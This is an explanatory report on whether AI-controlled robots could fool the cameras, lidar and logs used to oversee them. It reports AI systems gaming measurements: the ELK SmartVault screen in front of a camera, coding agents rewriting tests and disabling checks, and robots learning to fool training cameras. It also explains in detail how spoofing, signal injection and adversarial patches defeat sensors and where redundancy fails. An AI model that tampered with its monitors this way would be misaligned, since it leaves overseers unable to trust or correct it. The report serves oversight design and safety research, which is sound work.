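# Could AI-controlled robots defeat the cameras and sensors that oversee them?

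## How robots are watched and what it means to fool a sensor

Embodied AI systems sense and act in the physical world through a robot, a vehicle or a drone. People monitor their physical behaviour largely through cameras, laser scanners, radar and the machine's own logs. Such monitoring, whether by people or by software, is called sensor-based oversight, and it depends on accurate sensor readings. Security researchers have shown many times that a sensor can be made to give false readings, nearly always with a human attacker in mind. An AI system in control of a robot might do the same to the sensors used to monitor it. Whether an AI system could do this is a separate question from whether it would, and no single study answers either.

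In a warehouse where a wheeled robot carries pallets, ceiling cameras might film the aisles and send the video to a server that the site operates. Detection software on that server picks out people and vehicles and raises an alert if a robot enters a closed aisle. A shift supervisor may have the same video on a screen and can halt the robot by radio. After a collision, the recording serves as evidence.

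Low on the robot's chassis sits a safety laser scanner, which measures distances across a flat fan of space ahead. Nobody reads its output in the ordinary sense. Electronics inside the scanner compare every distance with a zone that an engineer drew in advance, and if anything stands inside the zone they stop the motors within a fraction of a second. (Equipment with this job has to meet safety standards of its own.)

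The robot's computer also keeps a log of its estimated position, the commands it sent to the wheels, and any errors. Fleet software reads some of this live, and an engineer reads the rest when something has gone wrong. A log rarely stops a robot immediately, but it can lead a company to repair the machine, change its software or take it off the floor.

### From the scene to a judgement

Suppose a ceiling camera is used to check whether the robot is in aisle nine. Lamplight bounces off the robot into the lens, which focuses it on a grid of tiny cells. Each cell builds up electric charge according to how much light reaches it. A circuit reads each charge as a voltage, and a converter turns each voltage into a whole number. From then on, the system handles the picture as data. Software adjusts and compresses it, a network carries it to the server, and a detection model (a program trained to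 find objects in images) draws a box around the robot with a confidence score. If the score clears a threshold and the box lies in aisle nine, the system sends the alert. Alternatively, a person looks at the screen and decides whether the robot is there.

The physical layer is everything up to the converter: the scene, the signal that travels from it, and the sensor hardware. The chain is easy to write as nested functions. If *x* is the true state of the scene, the overseer receives

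verdict = *j*( *f*( *Q*( *h*( *s*(*x*) ) ) ) ),

where *s* is the signal that leaves the scene, *h* the response of the hardware, *Q* the conversion to numbers, *f* the software and *j* the judgement. The physical layer covers *x*, *s* and *h*, and ends at *Q*. The overseer never has *x*, only the verdict, and has to reason backwards from it.

An error that enters early passes through every later step, which limits what ordinary computer security can do. A digital signature on the video shows that nobody changed the numbers after the camera produced them, but not that the numbers match what was in the aisle.

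A laser scanner also infers objects from a measurement, in this case of time. It sends out a pulse of light and times the echo, and the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by about 15 centimetres. Lidar, the general name for distance measurement by laser, and radar, which uses radio waves, both depend on this kind of inference.

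A safety monitor can also misjudge an action when every sensor works. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, survey robots that use a world model, a learned model that predicts how the surroundings will change if the robot takes a given action. Some designs use this model as a safety checker. If its prediction is confident but wrong, a dangerous action looks certified as safe, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a "predictive safety illusion". This can happen without anyone deceiving a sensor, so a monitor's approval of an action it should have stopped does not prove that a sensor was fooled.

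### On-board and external sensors

A robot carries its on-board sensors, and their data usually pass through the robot's own computers. External sensors are separate from the robot, and its software does not handle their data. In the warehouse, the ceiling cameras are external, and the robot's navigation cameras and wheel counters are on-board. The logs also count as on-board here because the robot's computer writes them.

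Software that controls the robot may be able to drop a video frame, edit a position or leave a line out of a log. If it can, it doesn't need deceptive light or misleading patterns, because it can change the data after the converter digitizes the signal. Physical-layer evasion therefore matters most for sensors that the controlling software cannot reach. A study that shows how to fool a camera with light is much more relevant to an external camera than to one whose pictures the suspect system already processes.

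Liu, Chen and colleagues list "feedback provenance" among the properties that such a robot needs, meaning that its memory, logs, maps and execution records should stay attributable and trustworthy. They focus on outside attackers, but the requirement also applies when the threat is the robot's own software. A log is stronger evidence if another computer keeps a copy that the robot's software cannot rewrite.

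Where a sensor is mounted is only a rough guide to whether the robot's software can interfere with it. The safety scanner is on the robot, but its stop signal commonly runs over dedicated wiring to the motor circuit, so the main computer can't override it. A ceiling camera is separate from the robot, but if the camera server and the robot's computer share a badly separated network, the robot's software may be able to reach the video. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, found that middleware and networking (the software and links that connect a robot's parts to each other and to outside services) are among the less explored areas of robot security. There is therefore little evidence about whether external sensors are really beyond the software's reach.

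### What counts as fooling a sensor

A physical adversarial attack is a change to real objects or light that makes a vision model misinterpret the scene. The error arises in the software that interprets the picture, even if the camera works perfectly. The best-known form is an adversarial patch, a visible pattern computed to make a vision model miss or misclassify whatever carries it. A person watching the same video will often see both the object and the odd pattern, so the warehouse supervisor may notice an attack on screen that the detection software would miss.

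Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it registers as a real measurement, such as a pulse of light that a lidar unit registers as an echo when no object reflected it. Signal injection alters a sensor's output by applying physical energy to its hardware. It works because components respond to more than the quantity they are meant to measure, a weakness that researchers have modeled formally. Unlike a patch, both methods make the data themselves false, so a person reviewing the data has no accurate picture to check.

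People confuse deceiving a sensor with two simpler things, staying out of its view and damaging it. When a robot stays behind a rack, the camera accurately shows an aisle without a robot in it. The remedy is another camera, or a rule that a missing robot triggers an alarm. Damage, such as a broken lens or a cut cable, ends the monitoring, but the lost signal is easy to notice and a sensible system treats it as a reason to stop. Deception is worse for the overseer than either, because the record still looks normal. The line between deception and damage is not perfectly sharp. Strong light that turns the whole picture white leaves the camera unharmed, but for oversight it counts as damage, because anyone can see that the picture is gone.

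Liu, Guo and colleagues also separate attacks on a robot's sensing from cases where the sensing works but the AI model trusts text it shouldn't. Suppose someone puts up a sign with written instructions, and the robot's vision software reads them correctly, but the model obeys them as if they came from the robot's owner. In the survey, this case belongs under the "physical semantic environment", while an attack that disturbs light, sound or another raw signal belongs under perception and sensors. The two can look identical from outside, since in both the robot does the wrong thing after something in its surroundings changed, but they need different fixes.

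### Turning the roles around

In almost all of this literature, the robot is the target of the attack. For a survey of robots that large AI models help to control, Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, up to 15 August 2026. They describe each attack by the first trust boundary it breaks, its method, the path along which the error spreads, and the final effect. A trust boundary is a point where information passes into a part of the system that relies on it. They model the robot as a loop. It uses the user's task and its sensor readings to estimate the state of the world, make a plan and act. The action changes the world, which the sensors then read again.

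That loop does not include an overseer. A ceiling camera would give someone else a separate view of the same world, to compare with what the robot should be doing. In the reversed case, where the robot fools its overseer, the first broken boundary is in that separate view, and the attacker is the robot being watched. Liu, Chen and colleagues don't cover this case either. They separate "endogenous" threats from those that arrive through sensors, prompts or networks, but by endogenous they mean flaws that somebody implanted in the data, the weights or the learned dynamics. Their survey includes compromised cameras and lidar units because these corrupt the robot's view of the world, harming both the robot and the people who rely on it.

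A laboratory result about a type of sensor is evidence about overseers' sensors too, because an image sensor responds to light in the same way whether it guides a robot or watches one. The circumstances of an attack carry over much less well. A human attacker chooses the time and the equipment, and can walk away. A warehouse robot has the body its maker gave it, and its job sends it down particular aisles, under cameras that somebody else installed. But it may pass the same camera thousands of times, and it has a reason to be there.

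Both surveys also stress that physical attacks can be fragile. Liu, Guo and colleagues note that an attack on a real robot has to work within constraints of viewing angle, distance, occlusion, lighting and movement. Liu, Chen and colleagues add that a disturbance can be harmless in one state and hazardous in another. These conditions change constantly when a robot moves under fixed cameras, so causing one frame to be misread is much easier than falsifying the record of a whole shift.

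Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that their paper counts measure research attention, not how often attacks happen. By the same reasoning, the near-absence of studies with the robot as attacker is weak evidence that the problem is small, because few people have looked.

### Ability, opportunity and tendency

For a robot to defeat its monitors, three things would have to hold together. It would need the ability to produce a false reading, the opportunity to do so where it works, and a tendency to behave that way. In the notation of probability,

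P(defeat) = P(tendency) × P(opportunity | tendency) × P(ability | tendency and opportunity),

where the bar means "given". Nobody can fill in these numbers today. The formula is still useful, because it shows that an overseer who drives any one factor close to zero is safe whatever the others are. It also shows why the factors cannot be estimated in isolation and then multiplied: a system with the tendency might look for opportunities that an indifferent one would never come across.

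Evidence on whether robots could fool sensors comes partly from theoretical work on which measurements anyone could fake in principle. Laboratory experiments and measurements on commercial products show which sensors people, rather than robots, have fooled, often with equipment that a pallet robot does not carry. Experiments in robot learning are fewer but more relevant, because in them the robot itself produces the misleading view.

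A robot's opportunity to defeat monitoring depends on how the site is built and run, including which sensors its software can reach, whether a second sensor would contradict a false reading, and who responds to an alarm. Engineering practice, standards and tests of defences are all relevant evidence. Case records of people and organisations that defeated monitoring also help because they show how oversight fails in daily use, although the motives in those cases are human.

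Tendency is the hardest to study. It can arise without anything like malice, because training a robot on a score computed from camera images can favour behaviour that looks right to the camera whether or not the task got done. Robots trained against camera-based judges therefore provide evidence on tendency as well as ability, and the rest of the evidence comes from behaviour tests of AI models that control robots. Records from working robots are of limited help, because a few strange readings among many ordinary errors prove very little about what caused them. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which still makes 100 mistakes a day.

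### How many robots there are

Most robots in use today are not the kind of embodied AI systems that raise concern. Rachman and colleagues describe most deployed robots as single-purpose machines for repetitive tasks. Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The warehouse robot belongs to a smaller and more mobile group, professional service robots. Almost 250,000 of these were sold in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

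Humanoid robots get the attention, and their numbers are rising fast from a low base. Rachman and colleagues put shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026, citing a press release by the Japanese market research firm Yano Research for the projection. That projection now looks too high. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* put shipments in the first half of the year at just over 22,000, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) put them at 19,100. Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). To reach 82,000, makers would have to ship about 44,000 in the last quarter, more than in the previous nine months. A total between 50,000 and 60,000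 seems more likely, roughly the range that Counterpoint and TechNode projected in August.

A later release from Yano Research itself also gives reason to question the figure of 82,000 humanoids. In *フィジカルAI世界市場に関する調査を実施（2026年）* (2026), Yano Research (矢野経済研究所) expects shipments of robots that use "physical AI" to grow from about 70,000 in 2025 to about 100,000 in 2026. Those totals cover seven categories, including drones and industrial arms, so 82,000 humanoids would leave little room for the rest unless many humanoids fall outside the definition. They may, because the term is loose. The field has not agreed on a definition, so *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes one that covers systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback.

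Other counts differ for similar reasons. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) gives the IFR's 2025 sales figure of 7,000, which excludes consumer and military machines. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts production that year above 20,000. Forecasts for 2026 range from 16,000 (Berg Insight, reported by I-Connect007) to 90,000 (Bank of America, cited in the Reuters article).

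Shipment figures also overstate how many humanoids do unsupervised work. Interact Analysis found that real-world use rose by 10% in 2025 while production grew tenfold. The IFR told Reuters that research institutions and companies that needed training data bought many of that year's machines. In the first half of 2026, warehousing and logistics accounted for 5% of the humanoids that Counterpoint counted, or about 1,100. The IFR says many humanoids in use still need a remote human operator. An operator who steers by the robot's own cameras relies on on-board sensors.

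## Theoretical arguments about sensor tampering and the limits of sensors

Two bodies of theory are relevant to whether a robot would or could defeat its monitors. AI safety researchers have asked why a system trained on sensor readings might start falsifying them. Security researchers and control engineers have asked how much false data an overseer can tolerate, regardless of who supplies it.

### The diamond in the vault

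*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) bases its argument about incentives on an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. The report was published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The SmartVault guards a diamond with robot arms, trap doors and other machinery. Anyone watching can understand some of its actions, such as opening the front door, but not long sequences of actions. The owners therefore can't judge a plan by reading it, so they judge it by what the camera shows.

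To run the vault, the owners train a model to predict what the camera will record after any sequence of actions. A search procedure then compares possible sequences and picks the one whose predicted video looks best:

chosen plan = the *a* that maximises score( video(*a*) ).

Christiano and colleagues write that "some futures look great on camera but are actually catastrophically bad". A video of a diamond on its pedestal usually means that the diamond is there. But suppose a search scores plans only by the video they would produce, and in one plan a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera that displays the old view. This plan gets the same score as one that keeps the diamond safe, because the videos match. If the real diamond is hard to defend and the screen works every time, the search will favour the screen, without any aim of deceiving anyone.

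They also saw some hope, because a model that correctly predicts the video after the theft has to represent the screen somehow. Otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. The model therefore contains information about the tampering that the video doesn't show, and getting that information out is called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). An obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on easy cases where the owners know the answer.

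Two very different reporters would pass that training. One, the "direct translator", translates what the model represents about the vault. The other, the "human simulator", works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as the answer. ARC's *ELK prize results*, from a competition for solutions, compares their answers when the screen is up. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still on the pedestal. They agree in every easy case, so only labelled examples of successful tampering would separate them, and the owners can't label those cases because they can't recognise them.

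### What another sensor adds

Installing more sensors, which is most people's first suggestion, helps but may not prevent tampering. A screen in front of one camera does not affect a second camera across the room, and a pressure plate under the pedestal would register the missing weight. But the search now scores plans on all of these readings together, and some plan may satisfy all of them.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives a compact way to write this down. Let *M* be the set of measurements in use and *s* a failure. Then

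δ(*s*, *M*) = 1 if at least one measurement in *M* leaves its acceptable range, and 0 otherwise.

A failure with δ = 0 stays hidden for as long as *M* stays the same. People discover it when they add a monitor, when harm appears somewhere that *M* doesn't cover, or when somebody inspects the results directly. A new camera can change δ from 0 to 1 for a particular failure, but it can't show that no other failures with δ = 0 remain.

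ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes the same difficulty in more sophisticated schemes. The owners could train the model without requiring it to predict certain sensors, then use those sensors' readings to label the training examples. But a capable model may be able to work out where the hidden sensors are, either by seeing them or from the owners' past habits. Training could then produce a reporter that predicts every reading, including the hidden ones, and answers as a person would after seeing them all.

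The owners could also investigate afterwards, perhaps by building an X-ray machine to see if the room is really empty. That fails if the tampering has also reached the instruments that record the result. It also fails if an AI system designs the investigation, because an experiment can itself do the tampering and produce alarming evidence about a normal room. Counting steps does not always distinguish exposing old tampering from faking new tampering, although exposing it might be expected to take fewer steps. ARC gives a numerical counterexample in which 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to expose. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes 10 steps, which looks suspiciously short. After 1,100 steps, it takes 100, about as many as a fresh attempt at tampering would need, so the room with the most tampering looks no more suspicious than an untouched one.

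ARC argues that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how probable they are. One of its examples, in which an army of tiny machines rebuilds the contents of the room, is far beyond what a pallet robot can do, but more modest lessons apply to a warehouse. An extra sensor helps to the extent that faking it takes separate work, and it helps more if the controlling software doesn't know about it. According to *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, no method can work even in principle if the thief put up the screen before the first reading, because there is no genuine reading to compare with. A site manager can avoid that particular case by recording what the sensors show before the robots arrive.

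ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, rather than only whether it appears. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. A perfect replica would produce the same picture through different causes, and the model's internal computation might differ accordingly. ARC proposed testing this in a toy world with two cameras and a pressure plate, where a robot can push rocks and a diamond around. The detector would have to distinguish runs in which the diamond stayed put from runs in which diamond-coloured objects ended up in front of the cameras and something of the right weight landed on the plate. The whole method depends on a definition of an explanation, and ARC did not yet have an adequate one when it set out the plan.

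### Measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, extended the vault example to any task that people judge through several measurements. Measurement tampering happens when an AI system manipulates those measurements so that a bad outcome looks good. A coding model that rewrites its program's tests so that they always pass is also tampering with measurements. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, include interference with sensors in their definition of measurement tampering and consider the risk especially relevant to embodied AI systems.

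To study detection, Roger and colleagues built four text datasets. Every example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the trusted part of each dataset, the examples are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted part also contains "fake positives", in which every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. A detector trains on both parts but, like a real overseer, never sees the true answers for the untrusted one.

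The first dataset turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a list containing a diamond object. "Protector" and "robber" code then acts on the list, and three measurements check its contents for shine, hardness and the printed word "Diamond". In one fake positive, a rock of equal hardness has replaced the diamond, and altered code supplies the right shine and name. The researchers wrote templates for these actions by hand. The 29 easy templates may remove the diamond but never lead to tampering, while the 76 harder ones can. From these they generated 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs, with fake positives making up a tenth of the untrusted ones.

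For the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target and predicted what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by telephone and in the transaction records. In another dataset, the question is whether a function that passes all its test cases is correct. The researchers themselves describe the fourth, about conditions for rewriting a piece of text, as very artificial.

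The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 50%. The most successful method used failed tampering attempts. When two measurements in the untrusted set contradict each other, something has interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to tell these contradictions from trusted examples, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agree. It beat the simple baselines on three datasets but lost to them on the function-checking one. On the stories and the text-rewriting task, it scored well below a classifier trained on the true answers. The paper contradicts itself about the vault programs. According to the text, no method came close to the classifier trained on the true answers, but the summary table shows four that did.

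This was early work on small models (350 million to 7 billion parameters), and people had planted all the tampering. It measured whether a detector can catch tampering, not how often an AI system would attempt it. Later evidence of attempts comes mainly from software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites a series of studies in which agents switched off checks in code, leaked the answers to themselves or falsified intermediate results. It examines agents that revise their own harness, the code that runs and tests them. When such an agent weakens a check, the change passes into the next version, and the damage can build up over many rounds. A robot fleet that learned from its own camera records could have a similar problem, because a false reading could become training data for the next model.

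### Reasons to expect less tampering

An optimiser can exploit a trick only if it can find it. Training by trial and error improves behaviour in small steps, and a partial deception often scores worse than none, since a screen that covers part of the view just spoils the picture. ARC worries that some covert tampering may be brittle, meaning that any small change to the actions would ruin it, so overseers could not recognise it by its resemblance to clumsier attempts. But brittleness also makes a trick hard to find by accident. A planner with a predictive model could find it without physical trial and error, provided that the model correctly predicts what a camera would record during a manipulation that may be missing from its training data. These are strong reasons to doubt that optimisers will find elaborate deceptions. They are much weaker for tricks that are close to ordinary movement,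 and robots in training have already learned to fool a camera.

Honest work may also simply be easier. Suppose a robot earns one point whenever the camera shows a pallet in its bay. If it can deliver the pallet 95% of the time and a trick would work 60% of the time, training favours delivery. If the bay is so awkward that honest delivery succeeds only 20% of the time, training favours the trick. With a penalty *L* for tampering that overseers catch, and a chance *d* of catching it, the trick pays when

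0.6 − *dL* > 0.2.

With *L* = 2, a 20% chance of detection is enough to remove the advantage. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the risk is concentrated in nearly impossible tasks. One of GPT-4's stories follows the same logic, with a fictional AI system that has two months to make $5 billion and forges the bank's website instead. But the penalty applies only to tampering that somebody detects, so it rewards concealment as well as honesty.

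Another objection is that a robot that tampers with a sensor in one task may not do so in others. The SmartVault argument needs only a search within one task. The conclusion that a robot would treat every camera in every building as an obstacle requires a much stronger assumption, that the robot has an aim which persists from one situation to the next, and current systems need not have one. An arm that has learned to fool one training camera has learned a movement that may be useless under another. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found only a small number of demonstrations, under certain conditions, that AI models can mislead their evaluators, for instance by underperforming in a test. Many more cases have since been documented in software, but in most of them the agent is still gaming its immediate task. These cases make tampering within a task a practical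 concern, but the broader claim needs evidence from behaviour, which thought experiments can't supply.

### What a sensor responds to

If a robot did have a reason to falsify a reading, the sensor's hardware would affect how it could be done. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, start from a sensor that is supposed to turn a physical quantity *x* into an output *f*(*x*). A microphone should turn audible sound into a recording and do nothing else. Real components respond to more than that, so the actual output is

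*y* = *f*′(*x*) + *g*(*z*).

Here *f*′ is the sensor's true response to the kind of energy it is meant to measure, including amounts and frequencies outside its design range. The second term is its response to some other kind of energy, *z*. Xiao and colleagues call the intended response "in-band" and everything else "out-of-band".

A bright light can push an image sensor out of range. Each cell of the sensor can hold only so much charge, and beyond that limit the output stays at its maximum however bright the scene becomes. In symbols, *f*′(*x*) = *c* for every *x* above the limit. The second term covers cases such as a microphone that produces a signal when light falls on it. Xiao and colleagues sort physical signals into seven kinds, including sound, light, heat and mechanical movement, and chart the conversions between them in a seven-by-seven grid. A sensor is vulnerable if a chain of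 conversions leads from something an attacker can produce to an electrical signal inside the sensor.

The equation has one known value, the sensor's reading, and two unknowns, so an overseer can't determine the true distance from the reading alone. In the simplest case, where *f*′(*x*) = *x*, a reading of 5 metres is equally consistent with a true distance of 5 metres and nothing injected, or a true distance of 3 metres and an injected 2. A designer can shield the sensor so that *g*(*z*) stays small, measure *z* separately, or add a sensor with a different weakness.

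Better hardware would not have saved the diamond, however, because the thief's screen sends ordinary visible light through an ordinary lens and the camera records it accurately. Xiao and colleagues leave adversarial patches out of their model for the same reason. They also note doubts about how practical some laboratory attacks are, and compare the attacks by distance, cost and the knowledge an attacker needs. In their analysis, combining several sensors does not defend completely against out-of-band attacks, but tests of defences show that incomplete cross-checks can still catch a lot.

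### What a signature on a camera file proves

Cryptography protects data extremely well once they are digital. A signing camera uses a secret key to compute a short code from the bytes of each file. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the code, and the check fails if even one byte has changed. This works because the sender has a key and the message consists of bits.

A camera cannot authenticate the light that reaches its lens, whether from lamps, robots or screens, because the light carries no secret code to check. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, conclude that the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". Putting the sensor, converter and signing circuit on one chip protects the wiring between them from some kinds of interference but doesn't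 remove the problem. Researchers have corrupted the readings of motion sensors with digital-only output by interfering with the moving parts inside.

A valid signature on a camera file therefore proves that a device holding a particular key signed exactly these bytes, assuming the key hasn't leaked. If the camera also signs a protected clock or counter reading, the signature helps show when the camera made the file or where the file falls in a sequence. But the signature would be valid even if the camera had filmed the thief's screen instead of the real scene.

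Signing is still worthwhile because it stops the robot's software from editing the files undetected, leaving only physical attacks, which are harder. (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted that, as of their survey, researchers had openly carried out signal injection only in laboratories.) An overseer can also partly authenticate the scene by acting on it. In a method that control engineers call watermarking, the monitor introduces a small, secret, random disturbance and checks that the measurements show its effect. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that this requires the monitor to control something in the physical system. A camera would meet that requirement if it could vary the aisle's lamps, but not if it only receives light.

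### How many false sensors an overseer can survive

Since no reading can vouch for itself, the overseer has to compare several. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, whose final version appeared in 2014, worked out how far comparison can go. They describe a physical system by its state *x*, such as a position and a speed, which changes from one moment to the next by a known rule:

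*x*(*t*+1) = *A* *x*(*t*),  *y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

The vector *y* holds the readings of *p* sensors, and *e* holds the attacker's changes to them. Each entry in *e* is always zero if its sensor is uncorrupted, and otherwise can be any number at any time. The overseer knows *A* and *C* but not which sensors are corrupted, and has to work out *x*.

Four sensors are enough to see the limit. Suppose two of them place a robot 2 metres from a closed aisle and two place it 10 metres away. Perhaps the robot is at 2 metres and the second pair is false, or perhaps it is at 10 and the first pair is. The data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however clever. Fawzi and colleagues prove the general version. An overseer can always recover the state despite *q* corrupted sensors if, and only if, any two different states would produce different honest readings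 on more than 2*q* sensors:

| supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*ᵀ⁻¹*z*) | > 2*q* for every *z* ≠ 0.

Here *z* is the difference between two states, "supp" gives the sensors that would register it, and *T* is the number of time steps. If only 2*q* sensors register the difference, an attacker can corrupt half of them and create the same deadlock as in the four-sensor example. So *q* is always less than *p*/2. For almost all systems, the maximum *q* is ⌈*p*/2 − 1⌉, which is *p*/2 − 1 rounded up. Such a system can tolerate one false sensor if it has three or four sensors, and two if it has five.

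The median of five sensor readings illustrates the result. Suppose the closed aisle is 2 metres away, three honest sensors read 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and two corrupted sensors report 10. The median is 2.1, and it would stay within the range of the honest readings however extreme the two false ones became, whereas the average is already 5.2. If the sensor that read 2.1 is also corrupted and reports 10, the median becomes 10. Three false readings don't always succeed, since the median would be 2.0 if the third sensor reported 0 instead, but an attacker who coordinates them will succeed.

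The jump matters if the estimate controls an alarm, because an alarm set to sound within 3 metres of the aisle would sound at an estimate of 2.1 metres but not at 10 metres. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which studies learned controllers for mobile phone networks, argues more generally that even where state recovery degrades gradually, a safety guarantee built on it can fail all at once.

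The overseer needs redundant sensors for the particular fact it is checking. If a site has five ceiling cameras but only two cover aisle nine, only those two can show whether a robot is there. The condition becomes 2 > 2*q*, which fails if even one camera is false. The overseer would see that the two cameras disagree but could not tell which to believe. Later work calls the requirement 2*q*-sparse observability, meaning that the remaining sensors still determine the state after the loss of any 2*q*. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) still gives this as the standard condition. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) applies the idea to nonlinear systems and notes that engineers can check a design for it in advance.

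Checking whether a large system meets the basic redundancy condition can be slow. The direct method examines every subset of the sensors, 32 subsets for five sensors and over a million for twenty, and Fawzi and colleagues thought a much faster general method was unlikely. Recovering the system's state can be just as slow, but *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) shows that a majority vote on each part of the state is enough when the sensors meet a stricter redundancy condition. The vote does not apply when even the basic condition fails.

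*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents methods that can, under certain conditions, recover the state even when half or more of the sensors are corrupted. This doesn't contradict the limit from Fawzi and colleagues, who require success against every possible attack, including one whose false readings agree perfectly with each other and with the laws of motion. The newer methods exploit the inconsistencies that less careful attacks leave. That is encouraging in practice, but it doesn't guarantee recovery against a careful attacker.

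Two of Fawzi and colleagues' assumptions fit a suspect robot poorly. They assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed, reasoning that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. But a robot that drives under one camera after another might affect different cameras at different moments. Their basic result also allows for steering commands only if the overseer knows them, and a suspect robot's own report of its commands also needs checking. Without a reliable record of the commands, the laws of motion help the overseer much less. Fawzi and colleagues extend some of their results to false commands, but the problem becomes harder.

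### What independence is worth

The theorem concerns how many sensors give false readings. It doesn't give the probability that three of five will do so at once, which depends mostly on whether the sensors fail for separate reasons.

Suppose a trick fools each of three sensors 10% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, it fools all three 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or once in a thousand attempts. Now suppose that some shared cause, with a 5% chance of occurring, fools all three together. The chance of total failure is then at least 5%, fifty times higher. Each sensor may still have a failure rate of exactly 10% when somebody tests it alone. In that case each one fails about 5.3% of the time when the shared cause is absent, and the chance that all three fail is

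0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%.

Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause. Adding two more sensors of the same kind would reduce the failure probability from 0.1% to 0.001% if the sensors failed independently, but the actual probability would stay at 5%.

The 0.1% figure also assumes that any single dissenting sensor triggers an alarm, a rule that brings more false alarms. If the overseer goes by the majority instead, two false sensors out of three are enough to mislead it, which happens 2.8% of the time even when the sensors are fully independent. With five independent sensors, a false majority occurs about 0.9% of the time. If there is a 5% chance that a shared cause makes all the sensors false at once, a false majority occurs at least 5% of the time with either three or five sensors.

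Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the possible causes are usually ordinary. Three cameras of the same model have the same *f*′ and *g*, so whatever disturbs one may disturb the others. They may also rely on one power supply, one server or one detection model. A camera and a floor scale have less in common, and the thief's screen has no effect on a scale. An attacker who can choose when to act also links the sensors' failures, because conditions that weaken one sensor often weaken those nearby. If each sensor has a 10% chance of being fooled, but fooling the first raises the chance for each of the others to 50%, all three fail 2.5% of the time, even if they share no components.

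If the probability of the shared cause fell from 5% to 1%, and each sensor still failed 10% of the time overall, the chance of all the sensors failing together would fall to about 1.1%. Adding ten more sensors exposed to the original shared cause would leave that chance at 5%.

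## Laboratory experiments on fooling cameras and other sensors

The percentages in those calculations are invented, but researchers have measured real ones, mostly for cameras. Within a single experiment, they can range from almost zero to two thirds depending on the camera's position. Nearly all the experiments targeted a vision model or a single sensor rather than a whole monitoring system with human operators.

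### From printed pictures to clothing

Early research on fooling vision models showed that very slight changes to the pixels of an image file could make a model mislabel it. These results had little bearing on physical oversight, because someone who can alter the pixels of an overseer's video already has access to the data. But in 2016, Kurakin and colleagues showed that the effect could survive in the physical world. A model could still misread an altered picture after someone had printed it and photographed the print.

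Many alterations fail when a model sees them through a camera. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey that now covers work up to 2025, explains that distance, angle, lighting and the camera's own processing all distort a pattern before it reaches the model. The camera may not pick up changes that are too faint for a person to notice, so physical patterns tend to be bold.

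By 2018 researchers had attacked face recognition and road-sign recognition in this way, with mixed results. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reviews several of the road-sign experiments. One set of altered images fooled a detector throughout a digital sequence but failed in most of the sequence in the physical world. Stickers on a stop sign fooled another detector, but only indoors and at short range. Zhao and colleagues then reached a 72% success rate on real roads, with a car driving at a constant 30 km/h.

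The difficulty of an attack depends partly on the type of model. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, which give a whole picture one label and don't have to locate anything. A ceiling camera in a warehouse needs a detector, because the robot has to be found before its position can be judged.

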